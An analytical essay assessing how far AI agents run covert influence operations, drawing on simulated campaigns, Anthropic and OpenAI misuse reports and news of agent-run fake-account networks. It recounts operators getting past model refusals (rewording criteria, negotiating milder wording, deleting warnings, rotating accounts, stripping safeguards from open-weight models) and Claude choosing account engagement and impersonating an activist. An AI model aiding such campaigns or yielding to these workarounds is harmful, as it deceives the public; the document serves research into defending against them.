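The main experiments used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, with 1,000 operators and 10,000 civilians. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired each run with a baseline run that had the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. Their main result is "directional lift":

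lift = ± [(change in average opinion with the campaign) − (change without it)]

A positive lift means the score moved in the direction the campaign wanted. Lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of institutions. All three results were statistically significant with each matched pair of runs counted as one data point, which is a sounder test than the USC study's. The effects are small, at about 1% to 3% of the scale, even though the campaign had one operator for every ten civilians. In a separate run, the system handled 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians.

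Comparison with the baseline shows the effect of adding a thousand campaigning accounts to the platform, but not how much their autonomy contributed. The paper doesn't compare the agents with a fixed script that posts the same number of messages, or with operators that have no manager. A script might have achieved the same lift without the manager's adaptation.

The opinion scores also need care, because the civilians don't think about what they read and then report a view. When a civilian encounters a post, a model acting as judge rates the post, and a formula changes the civilian's score:

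change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

For example, suppose that a civilian whose trust in institutions is 5 sees a post attacking them. The judge rates the post's persuasiveness at 0.6 and its own confidence at 0.8. If the civilian's trust in the source is 0.5, the update rate is 0.1 and the other weights are 1, the score falls by 0.024, to 4.976. (These inputs are invented.)

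Under this rule, a post that the judge rates as hostile to institutions can lower a civilian's trust or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Once the operators had put relevant posts in front of enough civilians, movement in the intended direction was therefore almost certain, and its size depended on an update rate that the researchers had set. Real readers, by contrast, sometimes recognize propaganda and turn against whoever is behind it. The same model also wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were. The experiment does show that agents could keep to a message and get it seen. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator, and by the end of the second campaign, 43% of the civilians' own measured posts were about public institutions.

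### How autonomous the operation was

Olejnik writes in a blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, that the work shows that "AI systems can now operate the whole information campaign." He makes clear that the campaign ran on a simulated platform and that people set its goal and boundaries. The table compares that claim and the USC study with the eight stages of running a network.

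| Stage | USC study | IO Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Design personas | No, researchers supplied them | No, part of the setup |
| Obtain accounts | No, part of the setup | No, the simulator provides them |
| Warm up and maintain accounts | No separate warm-up | In simple form, before the first campaign post |
| Produce content | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |
| Coordinate accounts | Yes | Yes, with guidance from the manager |
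| Seed groups and threads | Partly, through replies to ordinary users | Partly, through civilians' conversations |
| Measure and adapt | Yes, from engagement | Yes, from engagement and the civilians' opinion scores |
| Replace lost accounts | No, none were lost | No, none were lost |

IO Factory does not meet the first meaning of "end to end", that AI does some of the work in every stage. Agents did at least part of the work in five stages but none in the other three, which all concern getting identities and accounts. Some of the five were also easier than they would be in reality. For example, the manager received reports of how far civilians' opinions had moved, which no real operator can get directly from a platform.

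The claim holds best in its second meaning, that no human is needed between stages, because nobody approved the moves from reconnaissance to narrative design or from amplification to adaptation. But the agents didn't plan the campaign's structure. Ordinary software started the next phase when the campaign met a preset condition or, in some cases, when time ran out. IO Factory is therefore partly a pipeline, though agents choose freely within each phase and a manager can send the campaign back to an earlier one.

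Duration is hard to assess because a simulation step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days. An agent can go through many steps without facing a password reset, a change in the platform's rules or a news event that makes its message absurd. The experiment did not test the fourth meaning, survival on a platform whose owner is looking for the network.

Neither platform had account verification, content moderation, bans or human users. Orlando and colleagues list the lack of moderation and suspensions among their limitations and add that campaign accounts made up a larger share of their platform than they would in a real operation. The IO Factory paper names platform moderation as future work, and Olejnik says security teams could add moderation and detection to the system. Simulators can include at least some of these features. *COSMOS*, the simulator described in *Evaluating Online Moderation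 Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), counts each agent's content violations and can ban agents.

"Fully autonomous" is therefore accurate in one of the four senses. Whether the operation was the first depends on whether reconnaissance and a warm-up phase are required, because the USC agents had already campaigned without human direction but had neither.

### Whether simulated audiences respond like people

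Both studies use language models to stand in for the public. In the USC study, models play the ordinary users and decide whether to re-share a post. In IO Factory, a model rates how persuasive a post is, and the formula uses that rating to calculate the public's response. The campaigns will look more effective than they would be with real people if models are easier to sway, and less effective if models are harder to sway.

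In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. They then gave models each person's profile, initial view and comments, and had them predict the person's final view. People often didn't change their minds, and the models predicted change too often. When people did change their minds, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The models were also no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find most convincing.

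Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the USC study, had the largest average error of the six main models, at 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Gemma 4 31B, the IO Factory model, had a smaller error of 0.69 in an additional test. A simulated audience that shifts slightly after almost everything it reads would make a campaign appear to make steady progress when most real readers would have ignored it.

Those predictions also started from the person's true opinion. When the models had to guess the initial opinion from demographic and personality data, all six failed to reproduce the final opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate over a long simulation, because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong opinions. The USC study took some care here by basing its users on real Twitter accounts, but someone's side in 2020 is only a rough guide to what would persuade them.

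Models standing in for people can be either too easy or too hard to persuade. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was far too easily persuaded and GLM-4.7 was too hard to persuade, so no single correction would turn a simulated effect into a human one. Using several models wouldn't necessarily help either, because they agreed with one another much more than with people.

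The models also underweighted emotional appeals, which IO Factory's narratives are designed to include. A simulated audience might therefore underrate the posts that would do best with people.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that populations of simulated users often drift towards consensus, whereas real platforms are known for conflict. This bias could make it too easy for a simulated campaign to create the appearance of agreement and too hard for it to stir up division.

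Even the format of a prompt can change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. When the researchers rewrote the same personality description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents fell by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the same kind of change made a difference of about one point. The researchers argue that a claim about why something happens in a simulation needs to hold across different prompts and models. Two of the four, Jinyi Ye and Emilio Ferrara, also worked on the USC study. That study's claim about teammate awareness has not yet met this standard, because it comes from one main model and one wording of the prompt.

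This weakness is common. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of this type and found that researchers had not done enough to validate them. One remedy is to simulate something people have already done and compare the results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the simulated effect of an intervention with the result of a field experiment on human users. Neither of the two campaign studies makes this kind of comparison.

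### What the researchers say in reply

Both teams anticipate much of this criticism. Orlando and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as a comparison between conditions, not an estimate of real-world impact. This reasonably defends their main finding, because whether ten agents re-share one another's posts depends only slightly on how realistic the other 40 users are. The defense is weaker for the hashtag results, which consist largely of those 40 users' behavior.

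Schroeder and his co-authors go further, stating that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion." They put their assumptions about persuasion into a formula that other researchers can inspect and change, and they call for comparing the judge's ratings with people's ratings. They add that a simulation records who saw what and how the operators responded, which real platforms rarely show to outside researchers.

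The evidence on differences between models is less conclusive. Olejnik's blog post says that additional runs with Qwen3.6, GLM-5.2 and other models show that the system works across model families. The paper calls its runs with other models preliminary and says they don't establish that agents would behave the same way with each one. Both statements can be true if "works" means that the software completes a campaign.

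IO Factory shows that agents can plan, post, coordinate and adjust when a platform gives them accounts and never removes any. Even if its opinion scores are meant only to test the system, not to measure persuasion, a critic can still object that "the whole information campaign" leaves out getting and keeping accounts.

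## How much the models did in operations that AI labs shut down

The simulated campaigns had no platform trying to remove them, whereas the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI shut down were built for real platforms. The labs' reports show what people asked the models to do, and none describes a model running a network when given only a goal by its operator. The models mostly wrote text, and in a few cases they wrote the software that controlled the accounts. The clearest example of a model directing the accounts is from 2025.

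### A model that chose when accounts should engage

A commercial service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The operator gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. Claude helped keep the personas consistent and wrote their replies in the appropriate languages. It also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

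The network falls between a pipeline and an agent, because Claude not only wrote but also chose what an account did next, though only from a short list. According to a longer account of the case by Anthropic's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), software kept structured records of each persona's traits and past engagement. The service ran at least four campaigns this way, and it instructed the accounts to respond with humor and sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots. The political objectives followed clients' interests. Neither source describes Claude choosing a target country or abandoning a tactic that wasn't working.

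The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure may include every real account that a bot liked or replied to, so it is a poor guide to how many people responded. None of the content went viral, but this was not necessarily a failure, because the operator wanted long-term engagement.

Anthropic expected this kind of semi-autonomous operation to become more common as agents improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence cases. Some of the networks were much larger than the one from 2025, but Anthropic does not describe Claude choosing each account's likes and shares in any of them.

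### Models that wrote the control software

The largest of these networks had about a thousand fake X accounts and belonged to a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for managing and tracking the accounts. The software put each account through a warm-up period, and a setting controlled how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million views supporting Malaysia's prime minister.

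Claude also helped build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, using census data and millions of voter records. Claude rewrote articles for a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse and worked on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. It refused some requests, including after identifying one dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building.

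Anthropic says that the operator used Claude to "engineer and run" the fake accounts, but it describes software with settings for people to adjust. One way to tell whether a model runs a network or only helped build it is to ask what would stop if the operator lost access to the model. In Malaysia, the fake news outlet would have run out of rewritten stories, but the accounts could have kept generating views until something in the code broke. In the 2025 network, the model's decisions about what to like and share would have stopped immediately.

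Building the software is still a substantial contribution. Meliorator, the Russian bot farm's software, had a team of developers and the backing of a state broadcaster. A small company with a coding agent may now be able to produce something comparable. Banning a customer also has less effect when the model has written software, because the customer keeps the code.

The Malaysian network reached only Category Two on the Breakout Scale, with no sign that it had spread into real communities. Its dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. They counted likes and views that the fake accounts had generated, so they don't measure the network's real audience. The operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

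The Chinese team behind "Data Center Bandwagon" asked for similar help on a smaller scale, requesting code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI does not report that the team used the code.

In a surveillance case, Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts in the work of a customer it connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. Claude had written posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suggests the customer was building a stock of accounts for later use, but in its list of the handles, Anthropic describes them as part of a synthetic training corpus and says it does not believe anyone used them operationally. Some or all of the accounts may have been test data for the customer's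 software.

### Pipelines that produced fake news

A fake-news operation in Bangladesh sounds the most automated. One person in the rural district of Gaibandha ran it to promote the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A custom program used Claude to write batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Further steps turned the results into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube.

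Anthropic describes the operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight after setup. That description fits the labor, but the model made none of the decisions about what to do next. The operator chose the party, format and audience, wanted stories "hot and aggressive" enough for villagers to follow, and switched between 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

The known output was at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which matches about 100 batches. One person could have requested that many by hand, so the software probably helped most by turning the text into videos and publishing them. Anthropic says in one place that the program scheduled videos a month ahead and in another that it scheduled them months ahead. Either way, the videos couldn't reflect the week's news or how earlier videos had performed.

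LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, owned a larger pipeline that supplied about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts posted comments and amplified the sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Every prompt specified the same output format, an exact length and three or four internal links. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes turning one story into versions with opposite politics for different audiences.

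People chose which sides the network took, and its politics changed from country to country, apparently according to who was paying. It published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly supportive of the Congolese government. Anthropic suspects that the customers included someone with a stake in that country's conflict with Rwanda, but it couldn't confirm who the customers were.

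Once investigators had found part of the network, the rest was easy to link to it. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. They also all shared one hosting setup, which tied them to a single operator, just as two email domains had tied together the Russian bot farm. Anthropic rated the network Category Two and says it intervened before the network could build a real audience. It reports no refusals in this case or the Bangladeshi one, although the Bangladeshi operator had written that "no one knows the news is fake."

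### Agents with long-term memory

In one case, several people shared an agent called Viktor, which used Claude and kept long-term memory files in each of its workspaces. Anthropic linked the operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. Over time they added instructions on banned words, approved sources and account management, which let Viktor keep producing content without a person directing each session.

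The operators also used Claude to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

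This goes well beyond Meliorator, which generally avoided direct messages. It is weaker evidence that an agent could win strangers' trust, because the activist's contacts already knew him.

People supervised the operation closely. A committee approved material, and staff called correctors passed drafts to managers for review. At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political wing. The operation also used 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A separate automated pipeline coordinated posting schedules for a set of Instagram accounts. Anthropic reports no refusals, even of the impersonation, and rated the operation Category Two because distribution relied on the group's own media and amplifier accounts.

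Long-term memory had a simpler use in an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One person ran it through an AI persona called "Deadshot." In hundreds of sessions, the persona's instruction file gave Claude a standing mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, so the operator didn't have to repeat the instructions. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude acting on the mission unprompted. The operator supplied the topics, and Claude turned them into briefings, human rights reports for a front organization, and profiles of journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament.

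The operation also built and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, which the operator paid for. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude controlled them. On June 4, 2026, accounts in the campaign posted near-identical graphics about Sudan, which suggests that someone gave them all the same material. Agents that adapted to their own audiences would probably have produced more variety.

Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council that didn't mention the UAE. Anthropic's overview of trends describes ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session," but in its account of this case, Anthropic says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either, and rated the operation Category Three.

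### Who did each job

The table shows what the model, fixed software and people each did in these six operations. "Not known" means the lab's account doesn't establish who or what did the job.

| Stage | Commercial service, 2025 | Malaysia | Bangladesh | LKM news sites | MEK-aligned | UAE-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design personas | People and model | Not known | Not known | Not known | People and model | Not known |
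| Obtain accounts | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Warm up and maintain accounts | Software and model | Software | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Produce content | Model | Model, for news and dossiers | Model, then software for video | Model, for articles | Model, with human review | Model, for reports and testimony |
| Coordinate accounts | Model | Software | Software | Software, for the websites | Software, for Instagram | People |
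| Seed groups and threads | Model, in replies | Not known | Not known | Not known | Model, in private chats | Not known |
| Measure and adapt | Software, measuring only | Software, measuring only | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Replace lost accounts | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Of the 48 entries, 28 are unknown, including every entry for obtaining and replacing accounts. An operator could have bought the accounts, registered them by hand or used ordinary software. Claude is less likely to have done this work, because registering hundreds of accounts through an agent would leave a long record on Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic, which looks for novel misuse, would have good reason to publish it. The unknown entries are therefore mild evidence that Claude did not obtain the accounts, but they are not evidence about what other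 tools did.

The 2025 network also looks more autonomous in the table than most of its successors. It is the only operation in which the model coordinated the accounts, and one of two in which the model is known to have talked to real people. The labs do not describe a model that looked at the results and changed the campaign's strategy in any of the six operations.

### Teams that used models for writing

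In most of the labs' other cases, people ran the operation and asked a model for text. One operator in Kenya had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator chose the messages beforehand and used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic placed this operation in Category One.

Four separate users at Russian state media outlets had Claude edit and translate copy for publication. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, also spread false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. In one Russian state media case, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings. The outlets already had audiences. The published texts that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000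 views to copy that aired.

Users at three Iranian state propaganda institutions relied on Claude more for administration. It wrote operating manuals, designed systems of personas and compiled databases of targets. Distribution still took a lot of human work. At one institution's "content factory", dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services, and the institution paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels. Anthropic rated these operations Category Three.

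OpenAI's June report gives more detail than most on the stages missing from the table, because the Data Center Bandwagon team asked ChatGPT to edit its work reports. Those reports cover how to establish long-lasting accounts, use Facebook's groups and advertising, test different topics and audiences, and keep backup accounts. The team was evidently planning to do this work itself and have ChatGPT write comments and edit the reports. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li."

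The same report describes a second Chinese network, "Tech and Tariffs," whose operators requested batches of comments and political cartoons criticizing American trade policy. One operator called the accounts a "water army," a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with posts. OpenAI rated this network Category One. The news site CyberScoop reports that the two campaigns received ratings of 1 and 2, which would put Data Center Bandwagon in Category Two.

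ChatGPT had a similarly limited role in the Russian campaign around the International Burke Institute, whose website was full of copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the operators used it to write posts promoting the site and replies to real Substack users, often asking them to follow the institute. One operator also used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

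The institute seemed authoritative because it used other people's names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found that the site listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

The operation with the greatest reach in any of OpenAI's reports depended heavily on people who didn't know they were part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the fictitious leader of a research organization called the Social Research Center. Its Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had rated that high.

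The center hired real researchers in Latin America and paid and managed them in Mia Clark's name. According to OpenAI, the evidence suggests that they "conducted research tasks in good faith" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). ChatGPT was therefore not even the main writer for the organization at the heart of the operation.

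NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that fake material made up a minority of the workload. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) explains that some of these reports discussed pay and hiring and firing decisions, which helped convince OpenAI that the Russians controlled the center.

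ChatGPT produced forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake clip that the operation released, a Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia, prompted the government to issue a denial after a supposed water company employee claimed that it was about to cut off La Paz's water.

NPR connects the operation's wide reach with an incident that began in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority there and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one of the events. After a Polish outlet covered it too, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

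A model could have helped write the emails to the schools, but the deception worked because teachers obeyed what looked like an official instruction and journalists then reported on a real event. The deception didn't need a network of fake accounts. The operators' own reports require caution because OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for things they hadn't caused. The news coverage and the politician's response are better evidence because they don't depend on those reports.

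A Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude in a similar way. A coordinator had it write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria for scoring staff articles. The operators did the scoring themselves and then asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the coordinator relabeled the criteria in neutral terms and continued. The coordinator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. In both operations, the model helped manage human employees rather than replacing them with agents.

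OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines," which it rated Category Four. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

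The same people used the same model for both halves of this operation, but the articles did better because outlets with readers published them. NPR quotes Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, who thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write in a way that seemed authentic to legitimate outlets. But some placements required less persuasion than others. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

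OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," and that AI made some of the work easier. The 2026 scores of 4 and 5 were higher than any in OpenAI's 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, where none of five operations scored above 2. The higher scores came from planting stories in the media, a method that long predates language models, so they aren't good evidence that AI-run propaganda had become more effective.

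The middle ratings are also hard to compare between labs. OpenAI's 2024 report describes Category Two as activity on several platforms without a breakout into authentic communities. The Bangladeshi operation would fit that description, since its videos appeared on several platforms and channels and Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience, but Anthropic rated it a Three.

### What the labs cannot see

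Some operators use models from more than one company, and each lab sees only how its own models are used. The Bangladeshi operator's image prompts were probably for another company's model, because Claude couldn't generate images. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, so that operator had probably used both companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators may use different models at different points in their work.

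According to Lautman, invoices found by the research group INPACT also show that Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the Wagner mercenary group, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic linked the coordinator in the Central African Republic to Politology, and OpenAI found signs of a possible connection between Politology and Dark Clark. If one organization was behind both operations, each lab saw only part of its work, and a task that appears in one lab's records to have been done by hand could have been done with the other lab's model.

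The labs also lose sight of content once it leaves their systems. Anthropic says that it can't see an operation directly after it goes live, and then relies on public sources and information from other companies. It could not identify all of the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos or confirm how many real people engaged with the MEK-aligned accounts. This seriously limits the labs' ability to judge autonomy, because account suspensions and the operators' reactions to them happen on the social media platforms. A lab would struggle to tell from its records whether an agent had adapted well to a suspension or had never had its accounts suspended.

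When a lab bans an operator before a network has found an audience, as Anthropic did with LKM, the network's low reach is partly due to the ban. So is its duration, and nobody can tell how long the operation would otherwise have lasted.

The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel activity and that the cases are not typical misuse. That choice should favor unusually autonomous operations, so their absence is some evidence that few people were using Claude that way. But a lab can choose only from the operations it catches, and some of these operators made themselves easy to catch. The Iranian users repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation, and Dark Clark's staff gave ChatGPT their reports to superiors. A more careful group, or one whose agents needed few conversations with people, would leave less evidence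 for a lab to find.

The use of open-weight models remains the largest gap in the evidence, particularly about China. OpenAI learned of a Chinese strategy called "cyber special operations" from a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had also tried to get ChatGPT's help in planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI reports that the strategy emphasizes locally run Chinese open-weight models. It couldn't determine why the teams behind Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs used an American model instead.

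Anthropic's influence cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no use of the more capable Fable or Mythos models in any of them. The reports are good evidence that the operators these labs caught up to the summer of 2026 still relied on people to set strategy and on people or ordinary software for much of the distribution.

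## Reports of agent-run networks on real platforms

The strongest claim that agents have already run whole networks involves open-weight models, which no AI lab can monitor once an operator has downloaded them. On September 18, 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and used them to run fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. American officials told the Times that the agents had handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. If so, the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI caught are a poor guide to what the most automated operators can do.

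### The New York Times investigation

According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the operators modified the models to get around their safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened networks totaling thousands of accounts and filled them with posts about politics and current events.

The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli campaigns to two private companies. One of these was IntelEye, based in Tel Aviv and founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group.

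| | Iranian campaign | Chinese campaign | IntelEye's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Probably dozens | Unclear | About 1,000 that worked |
| Platforms | Probably Facebook and Instagram | Unclear | Unclear |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Unclear | Before Israel's 2026 election |
| Content | Memes and criticism of the Republican Party, from "ordinary Americans" | Unclear | Posts for and against Benjamin Netanyahu |
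| Audience | Nearly 80,000 followers | Unclear | Little success, according to the company |
| Who says agents ran it | Unnamed American officials | Unnamed American officials | The company's co-founder |

The "probably" entries depend on a match with another case. The Iranian accounts posted popular memes and tagged journalists and politicians, and their following was almost the same size as that of the Iranian network Meta removed in August 2026, so the two are probably the same. The network Meta removed had dozens of fake accounts, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026). If they are the same, most of the thousands of accounts belonged to the other campaigns, and the Iranian campaign, which had the largest known audience, was small enough for a few people to have run by hand, so its size is no evidence that agents ran it.

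### What "every stage" covers

News summaries of the investigation differ on how much the agents did. The Jerusalem Post says they handled every stage, while The Express Tribune says they handled "nearly the entire process". *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous"; Adelson, 2026), on the Israeli news site Ynet, calls the campaigns fully autonomous but then says they run almost without human involvement. The difference matters because any stage the agents did not handle could be one that still needs a person.

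Even "every stage" means only that AI did some of the work throughout, which is the first of the four meanings of "end to end". A person may have approved each move from one stage to the next. According to The Jerusalem Post, the newspaper describes an agent as a bot that can operate software and complete tasks without constant prompting. That description would still fit an agent that an operator prompted every morning.

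Officials described the campaigns as among the first in which agents built on Chinese models did this work, which doesn't rule out earlier campaigns that used other models.

Most of the evidence about autonomy would be on the operators' computers, in the instructions they gave the agents and the records of what the agents did. Platforms can see logins and devices, but an account opened by an agent may look much like one opened by an ordinary script. An intelligence agency with access to an operator's servers or messages could see far more, so the officials may be better placed than any platform or AI lab to judge what the agents did. They may instead have inferred it from how the accounts behaved, which would be much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't tell which, because the officials are unnamed and neither the US government nor any platform appears to have published a technical report showing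 that agents opened the accounts.

Meta has come closest to confirming the general trend. In August, according to The Jerusalem Post, it described AI in automated systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". But Meta was describing how much human work each post takes, not a network that ran without direction.

OpenAI disclosed the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines three weeks after the newspaper's report. The disclosure doesn't corroborate the report, because the Iranian operators used ChatGPT rather than a Chinese open-weight model.

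Officials and researchers described the campaigns as relatively crude. If anything, this makes the claim of autonomy more plausible, because a crude campaign requires fewer decisions. Posting popular memes and tagging politicians is easier for an agent than winning the trust of a local group. Even if the campaigns were highly automated, they would be little evidence of whether agents can do the harder tasks.

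### IntelEye's purchased accounts

The IntelEye case is the best evidence that agents have controlled accounts on live platforms, because a co-founder of the company, Maor Sellek, has described it on the record. He told the New York Times that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents used them to comment on posts and boost engagement, but Sellek said they weren't very successful.

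If the company bought the accounts, as it apparently did, agents did not handle every stage of this campaign. Neither the two simulations nor the AI labs' reports covered agents obtaining accounts. The Jerusalem Post does not explain why nine in ten accounts didn't work. The platforms may have suspended them, or the seller may have supplied accounts that were already useless. Only the first would show that platform defenses had stopped the agents.

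Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The posts for and against Netanyahu fit that explanation, since a company testing its software might not care who benefited, but they would also fit an attempt to inflame the argument from both sides. The motive makes little difference to the question of capability, because the agents were posting on real platforms either way. It does affect how far to trust the company's account of the results, since a company accused of manipulating an election has a reason to say that few people noticed.

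The Israeli influence-for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 may have been one of the two Israeli campaigns. If it was, the word "agents" may not describe it accurately, because it looked more like a pipeline.

### Two Six Technologies' study of X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of Russian and Chinese accounts on X, compares data from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and concludes that the operators are not widely using agents to create accounts. The number of active inauthentic accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase, and the accounts published half as many posts. Operators also reused old accounts for new campaigns. One account created in 2024, which identified itself with the United States, later shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister during that country's elections.

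Two Six thinks AI has mainly improved the accounts' content. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. Pro-Russia accounts now use a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with AI translation. Both groups now post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

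To find the accounts, the company combined expert judgment with machine learning. It used both supervised models, which learn from labeled examples, and unsupervised models, which look for patterns without labels. An account had to meet three conditions:

- It shared pro-China or pro-Russia content, which for Russia included anti-Ukraine content.
- It did not openly belong to either government.
- It posted automatically or misrepresented who ran it.

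On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged were inauthentic (precision), and the models found 83% of the inauthentic accounts in the test (recall). If a model with those scores flagged 10,000 accounts, about 1,400 of them would be authentic, and the model would have missed about 1,800 inauthentic accounts.

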